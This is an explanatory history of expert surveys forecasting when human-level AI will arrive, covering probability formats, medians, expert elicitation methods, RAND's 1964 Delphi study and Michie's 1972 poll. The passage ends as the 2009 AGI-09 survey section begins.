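# Early expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, and how they made forecasting surveys an accepted method

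## What a probabilistic timeline forecast is

A timeline forecast predicts when a given artificial intelligence (AI) capability will arrive, either as a date or as probabilities attached to dates. Most surveys on the subject concern human-level AI, which broadly means machines that match people across a wide range of intellectual or paid work, though the exact definition varies by survey. Researchers have asked experts such questions since the 1960s, and since 2009 they have regularly asked for probabilities as well as dates. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) gave the common reason that society needs some idea of when such technologies will come to prepare policies for them.

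### From a date to a curve

If an AI researcher says human-level AI will arrive "in 2040", she may mean that 2040 is the most likely year, that arrival by 2040 is more likely than not, or that arrival by the end of 2040 is almost certain. Her answer also leaves out how sure she is. A colleague who gives the same answer might be nearly certain of a date between 2037 and 2043, while she considers 2030 and 2100 serious possibilities.

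Percentile years remove much of this ambiguity. A respondent's 10% year is the year by which she gives a 10% chance that the event will have happened, and her 50% and 90% years work the same way. For example, her three answers might be 2030, 2040 and 2075.

| By the end of | Chance that the event has happened | Chance of arrival since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 40% |
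| 2075 | 90% | 40% |

The last 10% covers every later year and the possibility that it never happens. The answer "in 2040" didn't show this, or that her forecast is lopsided, with 40% of the probability in the ten years before 2040 and the next 40% spread over the thirty-five years after.

A graph of the forecast has years along the bottom and probability, from 0 to 100%, up the side. Her cumulative probability curve is a line rising through three points, 10% at 2030, 50% at 2040 and 90% at 2075. If T is the year of arrival, the height of the curve at year t is P(T ≤ t), the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. It climbs steeply through the years in which she thinks arrival is likely. It doesn't have to reach 100%. If someone gives a 15% chance to "never", their curve levels off at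 85%, so it has a 10% year and a 50% year but no 90% year.

Gruetzemacher and his colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves, to each respondent's answers, choosing the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Three points do not determine the shape of a curve, so any figure researchers read off it for, say, 2055 depends partly on the respondent and partly on the family of curves.

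Researchers collect the points in two ways. One is the fixed-probability question, in which the researcher names a probability and the respondent supplies the year. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used this format in their 2012–2013 survey, whose wording appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their paper. For each of the three probabilities, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". They had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so their answers are conditional, and a respondent who feared a devastating war could leave that fear out of her dates.

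In a fixed-year question, the researcher names a year and the respondent gives a probability. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half the respondents gave the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half answered fixed-probability questions. A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve under both methods, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the methods produced different curves in an earlier survey. It also found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which method is more accurate.

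### The median of a group

Each person in a survey gives a separate set of answers, and the usual summary is the median, the middle answer when they are sorted. For example, if five people were asked for the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and they answered 2030, 2035, 2040, 2080 and never, the median would be 2040.

These five answers have no mean, because "never" is not a number. Averaging the other four gives 2046, but this leaves out the most sceptical respondent. Leaving that person out would also make the median earlier, halfway between 2035 and 2040. Replacing "never" with 5000 gives a mean of 2637, a year that nobody in the group had in mind. The median stays at 2040 whether the fifth person answers 2081, 5000 or never.

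The median and mean differ widely in real data too. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and his colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when broadly capable AI systems would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For a 50% probability, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106. The form had no "never" box, so they counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one such answer.

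This stability also means that the median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. It would still be 2040 if the five answers were 2039, 2040, 2040, 2041 and 2042. The median is also easy to misread because it is a midpoint of midpoints. Each respondent's 50% year is the midpoint of their own uncertainty, and the survey's median is the midpoint of those years across respondents. A median 50% year of 2040 therefore means that about half the respondents gave a 50% year of 2040 or earlier, though some of them may be quite unsure of it.

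### Why ask experts at all

In *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a 2009 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues used two examples to explain the need for expert judgement. A gardener who wants the odds of a wet summer can look up decades of rainfall. Someone who knows nothing about sumo and needs the odds on the next champion does best to carefully interview leading coaches and commentators. The people who ran the AI surveys were closer to the second position, because they had no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to count and no tested model of AI progress to extrapolate from.

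Analysts in several fields have turned this kind of interview into a formal procedure called expert elicitation, in which experts state their judgement of an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the lead author of the climate report, is one of its best-known practitioners. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan presented it as a possible addition to other evidence for public policy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the slides for a talk based on that paper, he wrote more bluntly that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research and is useful when a decision has to be made before the science is ready.

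Morgan's other warning, which bears more directly on AI, was that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it. He thought this doubt should grow as a question moves away from well-validated science and towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave. The date of human-level AI depends on research budgets and company strategy as well as on computer science, so the doubt applies at least partly to forecasts of it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a 2018 study in natural resource management, cited research from many domains in which the usual signs of expertise (experience, education and the esteem of colleagues) had no correlation with good judgement under uncertainty.

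### How formal elicitation works

The organisers begin by choosing a small group of experts, looking for people from every serious school of thought. Science and engineering studies usually rely on about ten carefully selected experts, according to *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in the environmental economics magazine *Resources*. Even the World Health Organization's very large study of food-borne disease, completed in 2016, assigned its 74 experts to 134 panels that averaged ten members each.

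Next they define the quantity. Morgan's teaching example is a colleague's trip to the airport. "How long will it take?" is too vague, so he divides the trip into the walk to the car, the drive, and the walk from the car to the gate. For the drive, he specifies normal traffic, with no major accident, ice storm or presidential motorcade. Someone can then time the drive with a watch to check the forecast. Looking back over past studies, Morgan and colleagues judged that confusion about what a question meant could produce as much uncertainty as the choice of elicitation technique, or more. They thought careful pilot testing could remove most of it, though a protocol for a complex subject typically takes many months to develop. A question about "human-level AI" would likewise need to specify which tasks the machine must perform, which humans it is compared with, at what cost, and who decides whether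 it has passed.

Interviewers then warn the expert about overconfidence, the habit of stating ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists measure it with questions whose answers are known to them, such as the distance between two cities. They ask for a range so wide that the truth has only a 2% chance of lying outside it, and count how often it does. Morgan and colleagues reported rates from 5% to 50% across laboratory studies. Physicists have the same trouble. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bars on the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best estimate. (Those bars were one standard deviation wide, so an occasional miss is normal, but 25 years is a long one.)

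The warning does little good by itself, and neither do practice quizzes that show experts their own overconfidence. Morgan and colleagues had more success with what they called "stretching" questions, in which the interviewer asks the expert to explain how the true value could lie well beyond the extreme she has just given.

This is one reason interviewers ask for the extremes before the middle. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number even when it is plainly irrelevant. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25 in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in the group that saw it stop at 65. A best guess can also act as an anchor if the interviewer asks for it first.

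In the airport example, the colleague first puts the longest possible drive at 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. Morgan then asks whether it could take longer than that in normal traffic, and he says perhaps 65 and raises his maximum. He puts the minimum at 25 to 30 minutes. Morgan fills in the curve only after getting these limits. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40, so his cumulative curve is at 35% at 40 minutes and 98% at 60. He gives his best estimate last. The two follow-up questions raised his upper limit by 20 minutes, and a web form does not include them.

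Experts also have to give reasons. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) requires a record of them in every method it accepts. Morgan often brings along a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and who may point out that an expert's answer conflicts with a research group's work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts the group's instruments. Two such experts might have given the same number, so a reader needs their reasons to see which one had overlooked something.

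Formal elicitation deals with known sources of error, at considerable expense, but it does not guarantee accuracy, because the experts may be unable to foresee what they are asked about. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, health economists trying to establish standard methods for their field reported little empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which pooled 16 elicitations on the future costs of energy technologies, described overconfidence as a persistent problem.

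### Elicitations, polls and surveys of AI researchers

Expert elicitation differs from an opinion poll, which measures what a population thinks by drawing a representative sample and counting each answer equally. An elicitor wants to know what the evidence supports, and a head count cannot establish that. Morgan and colleagues pointed out that a lone outlier may be right about the physical world while everyone else is wrong. Morgan therefore generally prefers to show the experts' separate judgements side by side rather than merge them.

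Most surveys of AI researchers combine expert elicitation with polling. The respondents give probabilities, as in an elicitation, but they often fill in a questionnaire alone, with nobody to clear up a misunderstanding or question an extreme answer. The organisers then report a median for the group, as a pollster would, so the results are open to the same biases as a poll. Selection bias distorts the results when the people invited differ in their views from the experts they are taken to represent, which is an obvious worry when the survey is held at a conference devoted to building human-level AI. Non-response bias distorts them when the people who answer differ in their views from those who were asked and did not, and a long questionnaire sent to busy strangers makes this more likely.

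### The surveys in order

RAND, an American research institute, ran the earliest of these studies in 1964. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own over several rounds. Two questionnaires to AI researchers followed, in 1972 and 1973. For the first, the British researcher Donald Michie polled participants in a lecture series at University College London.

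In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and a colleague surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. Two surveys from Oxford followed between 2011 and 2013. The second, by Müller and Bostrom, went to conference participants, members of the Greek association for AI and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Between 2012 and 2015, other researchers collected existing predictions and tested them for patterns.

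In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, began by surveying researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences the year before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned some of the same people again. The 2022 survey went to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who had published at those two conferences in 2021. The 2023 survey went to more than three times as many people, from a wider range of AI specialties.

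## RAND's Delphi forecasts of automation, 1964

In 1963 and early 1964, RAND consultant T. J. Gordon and RAND staff member Olaf Helmer asked experts what the next fifty years would bring in six fields, including automation. RAND often advised on plans for the distant future, but Gordon and Helmer (1964) wrote in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that they had found hardly any tested methods for forecasting it. They chose the Delphi method over a committee meeting because in a meeting a good speaker can win with a poor argument, and people dislike giving up an opinion they have stated in public or disagreeing with a majority.

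*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes a trial from the early 1950s in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Their highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at first, and about three times the lowest after five questionnaires. Nobody could check the final estimates against a true answer.

### Who answered

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, so selection bias is a concern. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). The list of professions had no category for computing, so the automation forecasts can't be taken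 as the views of AI researchers.

The six panels dealt with scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Everyone also received the other panels' questionnaires, and some volunteered answers to those.

### How the four rounds worked

Gordon and Helmer illustrated the procedure with the science panel. In the first questionnaire, they asked panelists for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They compiled a list of 49 items from the replies.

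The second questionnaire divided the future into intervals, such as 1965–68, 1968–72 and 1997–2013, and a final one for anything later. For each item, panelists spread 100 percentage points across the intervals. Gordon and Helmer then estimated when each panelist's running total reached 50%. For example, if a panelist gave reliable weather forecasts a 20% chance of arriving by 1968 and a further 40% chance between 1968 and 1972, her total would rise from 20% to 60% over those four years and pass 50% about three-quarters of the way through, in 1971.

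Across the whole panel, the median 50% year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975. A quarter of the panelists gave a 50% year before 1972, and another quarter gave one after 1988.

Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, including this one. In the third questionnaire, they announced the consensus and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They also chose 17 of the remaining items for further study and reworded some of them. For these 17, they asked directly for the years by which the probability would reach 50% and 90%, and asked anyone whose 50% year was unusually early or late to give reasons.

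The fourth questionnaire included those reasons. One item was the chemical control of hereditary defects, which most of the panel expected by 2000. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was out of reach, so gestation outside the womb would have to come first. The panelists read this argument and gave their 50% and 90% years again. The median stayed at 2000, and the quartiles moved from 1989 and 2015 to 1990 and 2010.

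### What the automation panel forecast

The automation panel went through the same four rounds. Three of its final forecasts bear on machine intelligence or on people's use of it.

| Development | Median 50% year | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 and 1997 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984 and 2000 |
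| A direct link between a person's brain and a computer that extends the person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985 and 2600 |

The panel also expected an automatic translator with correct grammar. In Gordon and Helmer's chart, which ranks developments by median date, the translator comes between the computerised tracking of all aircraft (1974) and automatic decision-making (1979). Household robots and automated interpretation of medical symptoms come between automatic decision-making and the IQ-test machine.

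Almost everyone on the panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption. Of ten measures panelists proposed, they rated creating new kinds of jobs and retraining displaced workers among the best. They gave the lowest ratings to laws protecting household and service jobs from automation.

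The IQ-test machine is the closest of these items to human-level AI. The second questionnaire had instead asked about computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this question with the IQ-test machine in the third questionnaire, and the median answer was 1995. In the fourth, they added that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and the median fell to 1990.

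These changes made the forecast much easier to check, but they also changed its subject. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test and still be unable to run a laboratory or a company, let alone be the most significant intelligence on earth. The 1990 date is therefore weak evidence of when the panel expected machines to match people in general. The science panel, which had considered an item almost identical to the original one, expected that development to come decades later, if at all.

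### Probabilities as well as dates

By 1964, experts had already used probabilities to forecast when machines would gain certain abilities, and the study contained early versions of both question formats in later AI surveys, fixed-probability and fixed-year. The third and fourth rounds used fixed-probability questions. In the second round, respondents gave percentages for intervals, which provide the same information as answers to fixed-year questions. For example, adding up a respondent's percentages to the end of 1972 gives their probability of arrival by then. The war panel answered fixed-year questions directly, giving the chance of a major war within 10 and within 25 years.

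The 90% years also gave Gordon and Helmer a measure of the panelists' uncertainty. Across the science, automation and space panels, the median 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median 50% year. At that ratio, a 50% year of 1990 goes with a 90% year of about 2011. Gordon and Helmer didn't ask for a 10% year in the later rounds, so those rounds didn't record how early the panelists thought a development might come.

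Panelists also disagreed more about events further in the future. For an event with a median *x* years ahead, the quartiles were on average about ⅔*x* and 1⅔*x* years ahead. An event with a median of 2000, 36 years after the 1964 study, would have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024. Most of the published charts showed only the median and quartiles of the 50% years, so a reader could easily mistake the results for a list of dates.

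### Why the answers drew together

The gap between the quartiles narrowed for most of the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated. The final gap was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first, though for the automation panel it was 73% as wide. The narrowing may reflect experts learning from one another, but other changes between rounds may also have contributed.

One was the wording. The science panel's forecast for personality-changing drugs moved further than its forecast for heredity:

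| Questionnaire | Median for drugs (quartiles) | Median for heredity (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2050 (1984 and 2050) | 1993 (1982 and 2033) |
| Third | 2000 (1980 and 2033) | 2000 (1989 and 2015) |
| Fourth | 1983 (1980 and 2000) | 2000 (1990 and 2010) |

The item on drugs was first worded as the popular use of "personality control drugs". By the last round, it was reworded as the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. A panelist could move her date by decades only because she now understood the question differently. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the more precise wording had narrowed the range of dates, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

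The panels' membership also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. Of the 26 people who responded, only four answered every round and eleven answered just one. At least nine of the people in the last round had not taken part in the second. A range of forecasts can narrow because new people happen to agree with the majority, even if none of the earlier participants has changed their forecast.

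Gordon and Helmer left some items out of later rounds, even though opinions on them were far apart, because they considered them relatively unimportant. They said they could not guess whether opinions on those items would have converged. Other disagreements, such as the one about linking brains to computers, remained at the end of the process.

The forecast for the IQ-test machine is the best candidate for a case of the automation panelists learning from each other. After the third round, a minority argued that the machine would come sooner than the majority thought, because researchers would already have solved general pattern recognition. The fourth questionnaire included this argument, and the median forecast moved five years earlier. But that questionnaire also included the new definition of "comprehends", and at least four of the people who answered it had not answered the third. We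 cannot tell from the study which of these changes moved the date.

RAND staff tested the effect of feedback more directly in 1964, using almanac questions with known numerical answers. Brown reported that one group completed four questionnaires and saw information about the others' answers between rounds, while a control group completed two without feedback. The experimenters measured each group's error on a question as |log(*x*/*T*)|, where *x* is the group's median and *T* the true answer, so a median of half the true value counted as the same error as a median of twice the true value. The group with feedback reached a sharper consensus, but at the second round it was no more accurate than the control group. The control group's answers also drew closer together, even without feedback.

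Later RAND experiments suggested that knowledge played some part, alongside conformity, in how people revised their answers. How far they moved between the first two rounds depended on their distance from both the true answer and the group's median. Still, a narrow range of answers is weak evidence that a forecast is right, especially when nobody knows the true answer.

### The authors' objections and their defence

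Gordon and Helmer made many of these criticisms themselves. They thought many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of a development that would be gradual. One respondent warned that two people could agree about all the technology and politics and still give opposite answers because they read the question differently. The two months between rounds also caused problems, since some people dropped out and events may have changed the views of others.

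Another objection was that each panel covered so much ground that nobody could be an expert on all of it. One respondent said he would rather have the opinion of a single expert than the same opinion diluted by many poor guesses. Gordon and Helmer favored having respondents rate their own competence on each question. In later RAND experiments, a group's combined self-ratings gave a meaningful estimate of its accuracy.

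Gordon and Helmer replied to the worry that medians hide a lone dissenter by saying that Delphi gives her a chance to persuade the others. But they admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority views and let the panel criticise those reasons, even if this took another round.

One panelist objected that a forecast can change what it predicts. If experts announce that the United States is about to lose the race to the Moon, the country may redouble its efforts and win. Gordon and Helmer answered with a short mathematical argument. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. An honest forecaster needs a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, and there is always at least one if *f* varies smoothly. For example, if *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*, a gloomier announcement leads to more effort, and announcing 40% produces a probability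 of exactly 40%. An honest forecast is therefore possible, but Gordon and Helmer accepted that a panelist might still be tempted to give the answer she hoped would influence people.

The Delphi forecasts could not account for surprises, because a panel can narrow down the dates of developments people already foresee but cannot list discoveries nobody has thought of. One respondent thought this invalidated the whole exercise, since the future depends on inventions that do not exist yet.

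Gordon and Helmer's main defence of Delphi was that governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead and rely on somebody's intuition to do it. Ambiguous questions, doubtful expertise and hidden motives affect informal advice at least as much as they affect Delphi, and are harder to see there. The argument is reasonable, but the 1964 study had no comparison group to test it. Gordon and Helmer left open whether Delphi produced a better consensus than a round-table discussion. They also did not claim that their forecasts were reliable, although RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counted many of them as having come true.

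Robert Campbell later ran a comparison of this kind, which Brown also described. He randomly divided each of two graduate seminars in business forecasting into two groups and had them forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. In each seminar, one group used Delphi and the other used ordinary forecasting methods, with free discussion. The Delphi groups were more accurate. This result supports the method, but the students were forecasting familiar statistics over a short period, so it is much weaker evidence of Delphi's value for predicting when a machine that nobody has built will arrive.

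### From RAND to AI researchers

In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) remained hopeful about both Delphi and intelligent machines. He called the Delphi method of the time "a primitive precursor" of what computer networks would allow. He wanted future panels to consider how one development would affect the chances of another, instead of dating each in isolation. He also thought it very probable that by 2000 highly intelligent machines would collaborate effectively with scientists and engineers.

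Others soon adopted similar methods. At the company TRW, 27 technologists listed about 400 technical events that they expected within twenty years. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* credited the RAND and TRW studies with much of the early impetus behind futures research, but noted a slight disenchantment since then. Firschein et al. (1973) used Delphi to ask AI experts when particular products would appear.

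## Two questionnaires to AI researchers, 1972–1973

RAND did not list computing among its respondents' professions in 1964. In 1972, 67 computer scientists working in or near AI answered a poll on how long it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. That August, four researchers in California presented a Delphi study of when AI products would appear.

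### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie used the questions at a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence. Ten men met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives in London and New York. All ten had a background in machine intelligence except Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group also badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

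Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. They had to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence and when there would be "significant industrial spin-off". They also had to judge whether such machines would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, make it atrophy or leave it unaffected, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". Comparing the two copies could have shown whether five days of discussion changed anyone's forecast, but Powell reports no results from them.

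One participant, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, already held a view that did not fit on the scale. In April, he had told Michie that computer programs could probably become more intelligent than humans in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take. He thought that some fundamental discoveries were still missing and that researchers had probably not even identified the fundamental problems, so it might take five years or five hundred. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found no source for McCarthy's "five to 500 years" earlier than 1977, but McCarthy evidently held this view at least five years before that.

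McCarthy also doubted that the conference would be useful, though he attended. The group discussed several dangers, including the loss of control over systems too complex to understand and the use of intelligent machines by "political megalomaniacs". The participants nevertheless jointly concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they did not call for any action.

Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim it was too early to speculate, because the participants were comfortable making forecasts and some had funding to protect. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report to the British government that criticised Michie's research and recommended moving money away from building robots. The dispute could also have affected British researchers' answers in the larger poll, though it is hard to say in which direction, because an early date makes the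 field look worth funding and a late one makes its researchers look level-headed.

### Why Michie turned to opinion

Most of Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reviews what AI programs could do and how they did it. Michie listed seven abilities that even a basic thinking machine would need, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails, accepting new goals and learning general lessons from past successes and failures. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back did well on only one of the seven, because its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

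Michie could point to an experimental program for each of the seven abilities, although researchers still understood very little about how to make machines generalise. He thought complete systems of the most primitive kind were "not very far off", but said there was not yet an objective basis for predicting how long it would take to get from there to near-human performance. He could only record samples of subjective opinion and suggest what more objective studies might investigate.

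His seven abilities would have made a more precise survey question than the poll's "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", which leaves each respondent to decide which adult the machine has to match and at which tasks.

### What the 67 computer scientists answered

Michie graphed the answers, along with answers about industrial spin-off, what AI would contribute to the study of the brain, and what the study of the brain would contribute to AI. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table of what appear to be the same data. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, lists how many people gave each answer on human-level AI.

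| Years until adult human-level intelligence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The counts add up to 63, so four of the 67 are missing. They may simply have skipped the question.

The median answer is 50 years, which AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* converts to 2022. However, "50 years" could mean either about 50 years or more than 20 years but no more than 50. Muehlhauser chose the second reading and reported that 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later (the counts give 41%, and his figures add up to 101%). On his reading, the median lies between 1992 and 2022.

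How we read the "50 years" answer also affects how we describe the majority. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that most respondents expected to wait 50 years or more. If the answer meant about 50 years, that is true of 46 of the 63. If it meant 20 to 50 years, it is clearly true only of the 26 in the last row, who are a minority. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all participants expected human-level systems to take more than 20 years, which is too strong, because 17 of the 63 chose 20 years or less.

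Michie reported that about half of those who replied considered the risk of a "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines "negligible". Most of the others considered it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He didn't say how many people replied. The three words have no fixed values, so one respondent might call a 5% risk negligible while another calls it substantial. Most respondents thought success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. This is compatible with the answers about takeover, since a person can expect a good outcome and still see a substantial risk of a terrible one.

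### How the poll was run

Michie described the respondents only as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He didn't explain how the organisers chose them, and he didn't say whether the organisers approached 67 people or received 67 replies. If they approached 67 people, the question about human-level AI had an excellent response rate of 94%. If they received 67 replies, they may have approached 70 people or 700. Nobody can therefore estimate how much selection or non-response bias affected the results.

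Michie didn't name the organisers either, and AI Impacts considered it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell provides the best evidence that he did. She identifies the questionnaire as the one Michie had handed out at Villa Serbelloni and describes the poll of 67 as a later use of it. But her source for the larger poll is the *Nature* article, in which Michie wrote only that it took place "last year". A colleague may have distributed the forms, and some of the people at Serbelloni may have been among the 67.

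Michie described his respondents as computer scientists from two countries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that he polled participants in a lecture series at University College London, but there is no good evidence for this. The mistake probably comes from a note at the start of Michie's article, which says he based the text on special lectures at the college in November 1972. He did not connect the audience at those lectures with the poll. The difference matters because a lecture audience could have included students and curious outsiders.

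### Disagreement is not uncertainty

In the 1972 poll, 17 of the 63 respondents (27%) chose 20 years or less for the arrival of human-level AI. This does not mean that researchers saw a 27% chance of it arriving by 1992. Muehlhauser noted that the organisers do not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, so the poll contains no probabilities for human-level AI.

To see how much this leaves open, suppose that each person's answer gave the date by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not to have arrived. (The question didn't specify this.) Let *pᵢ* be the probability that respondent *i* would have given to arrival by 1992. The group's average probability is then

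(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₆₃) / 63.

Under this assumption, *pᵢ* is at least 50% for the 17 people who chose 20 years or less, and below 50% for the other 46. The published answers are therefore consistent with any average from 13% to about 63%. The average is 13% if the 17 gave arrival by 1992 exactly a 50% chance and the others gave it none, and about 63% if the 17 were certain of it and the others gave it just under 50%.

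A wide spread of answers doesn't show that anyone was unsure, because the respondents could all have been certain and disagreed. A narrow spread wouldn't have shown that they were confident either, because a single answer doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. McCarthy, for example, considered both five years and five hundred possible.

In a 1959 report quoted by Muehlhauser, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. His estimate assumed that it would happen within the next hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. He did not say how probable the range was, but he separated his central guess, his uncertainty about it, and the chance that the machine would not arrive for a very long time, which the 1972 poll merged or left out.

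Michie knew Good well from their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and he included one of Good's later papers in the reading for Serbelloni. In 1964, RAND had also asked its panelists for the years by which they saw a 50% and a 90% chance of a development. The 1972 poll improved on RAND's study by asking computer scientists close to AI, but it didn't ask them for probabilities, so we don't know what odds they would have given. It is still good evidence that they disagreed by decades and that hardly any of them expected human-level machines within ten years.

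### The Delphi study of AI products

Firschein and colleagues worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory in Palo Alto and the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park. They presented their study at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, at Stanford in August 1973. They believed that machines were still far from matching the complexity of human thought, but that it was important to understand what AI could do and how it might affect society because computer applications were becoming more sophisticated.

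They began by dividing AI into areas and imagining products that progress in each area might make possible. They then ran a Delphi study in which AI experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. The experts also judged whether the products' applications and social consequences were possible and whether they were desirable. The abstract doesn't give the size of the panel, the number of rounds or any of the forecast dates.

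The separate dates for prototypes and commercial products avoid a problem that Gordon and Helmer had recognised in their own study, which sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. A prediction of automatic translation by 1985 could mean a laboratory demonstration or a machine that an office can buy, and the two could be many years apart. The separate question about desirability also lets a reader check whether the experts gave earlier dates to the products they wanted, although such a link would not prove wishful thinking.

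Powell considers the study very similar to Michie's poll. Both relied on researchers to forecast progress in their own field, but it is much easier to check whether a product has appeared than whether a machine has reached adult human intelligence. Powell also quotes the paper as describing a "strong mood of optimism". In the same paper's table, the largest group of respondents put human-level AI more than 50 years away. The two need not conflict, since researchers can be optimistic about useful products and still expect human-level machines to take a long time.

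The study was part of a wider discussion at the conference. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence*, published in October 1973 in the bulletin of a computing society's AI group, mentions three sessions on AI's funding, applications and impact, and welcomes the "timely burst of attention". Michie later proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover the prediction of progress in AI. According to Powell, the Delphi paper was the only preliminary reading Michie recommended for the course.

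The table in the paper later led to double counting. A dataset of past AI predictions includes a survey on human-level AI attributed to Firschein and Coles, two of the paper's four authors, but AI Impacts concluded that this entry was apparently an accidental duplicate of the Michie poll. Only one survey of AI researchers on human-level AI is therefore known from these years. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005.

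## The AGI-09 conference elicitation, 2009

The computer scientists in the 1972 poll each gave one date for human-level AI and no probabilities. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington DC for a range of dates with a probability for each. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarised the answers for readers of *h+ Magazine*. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) gave the full results in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

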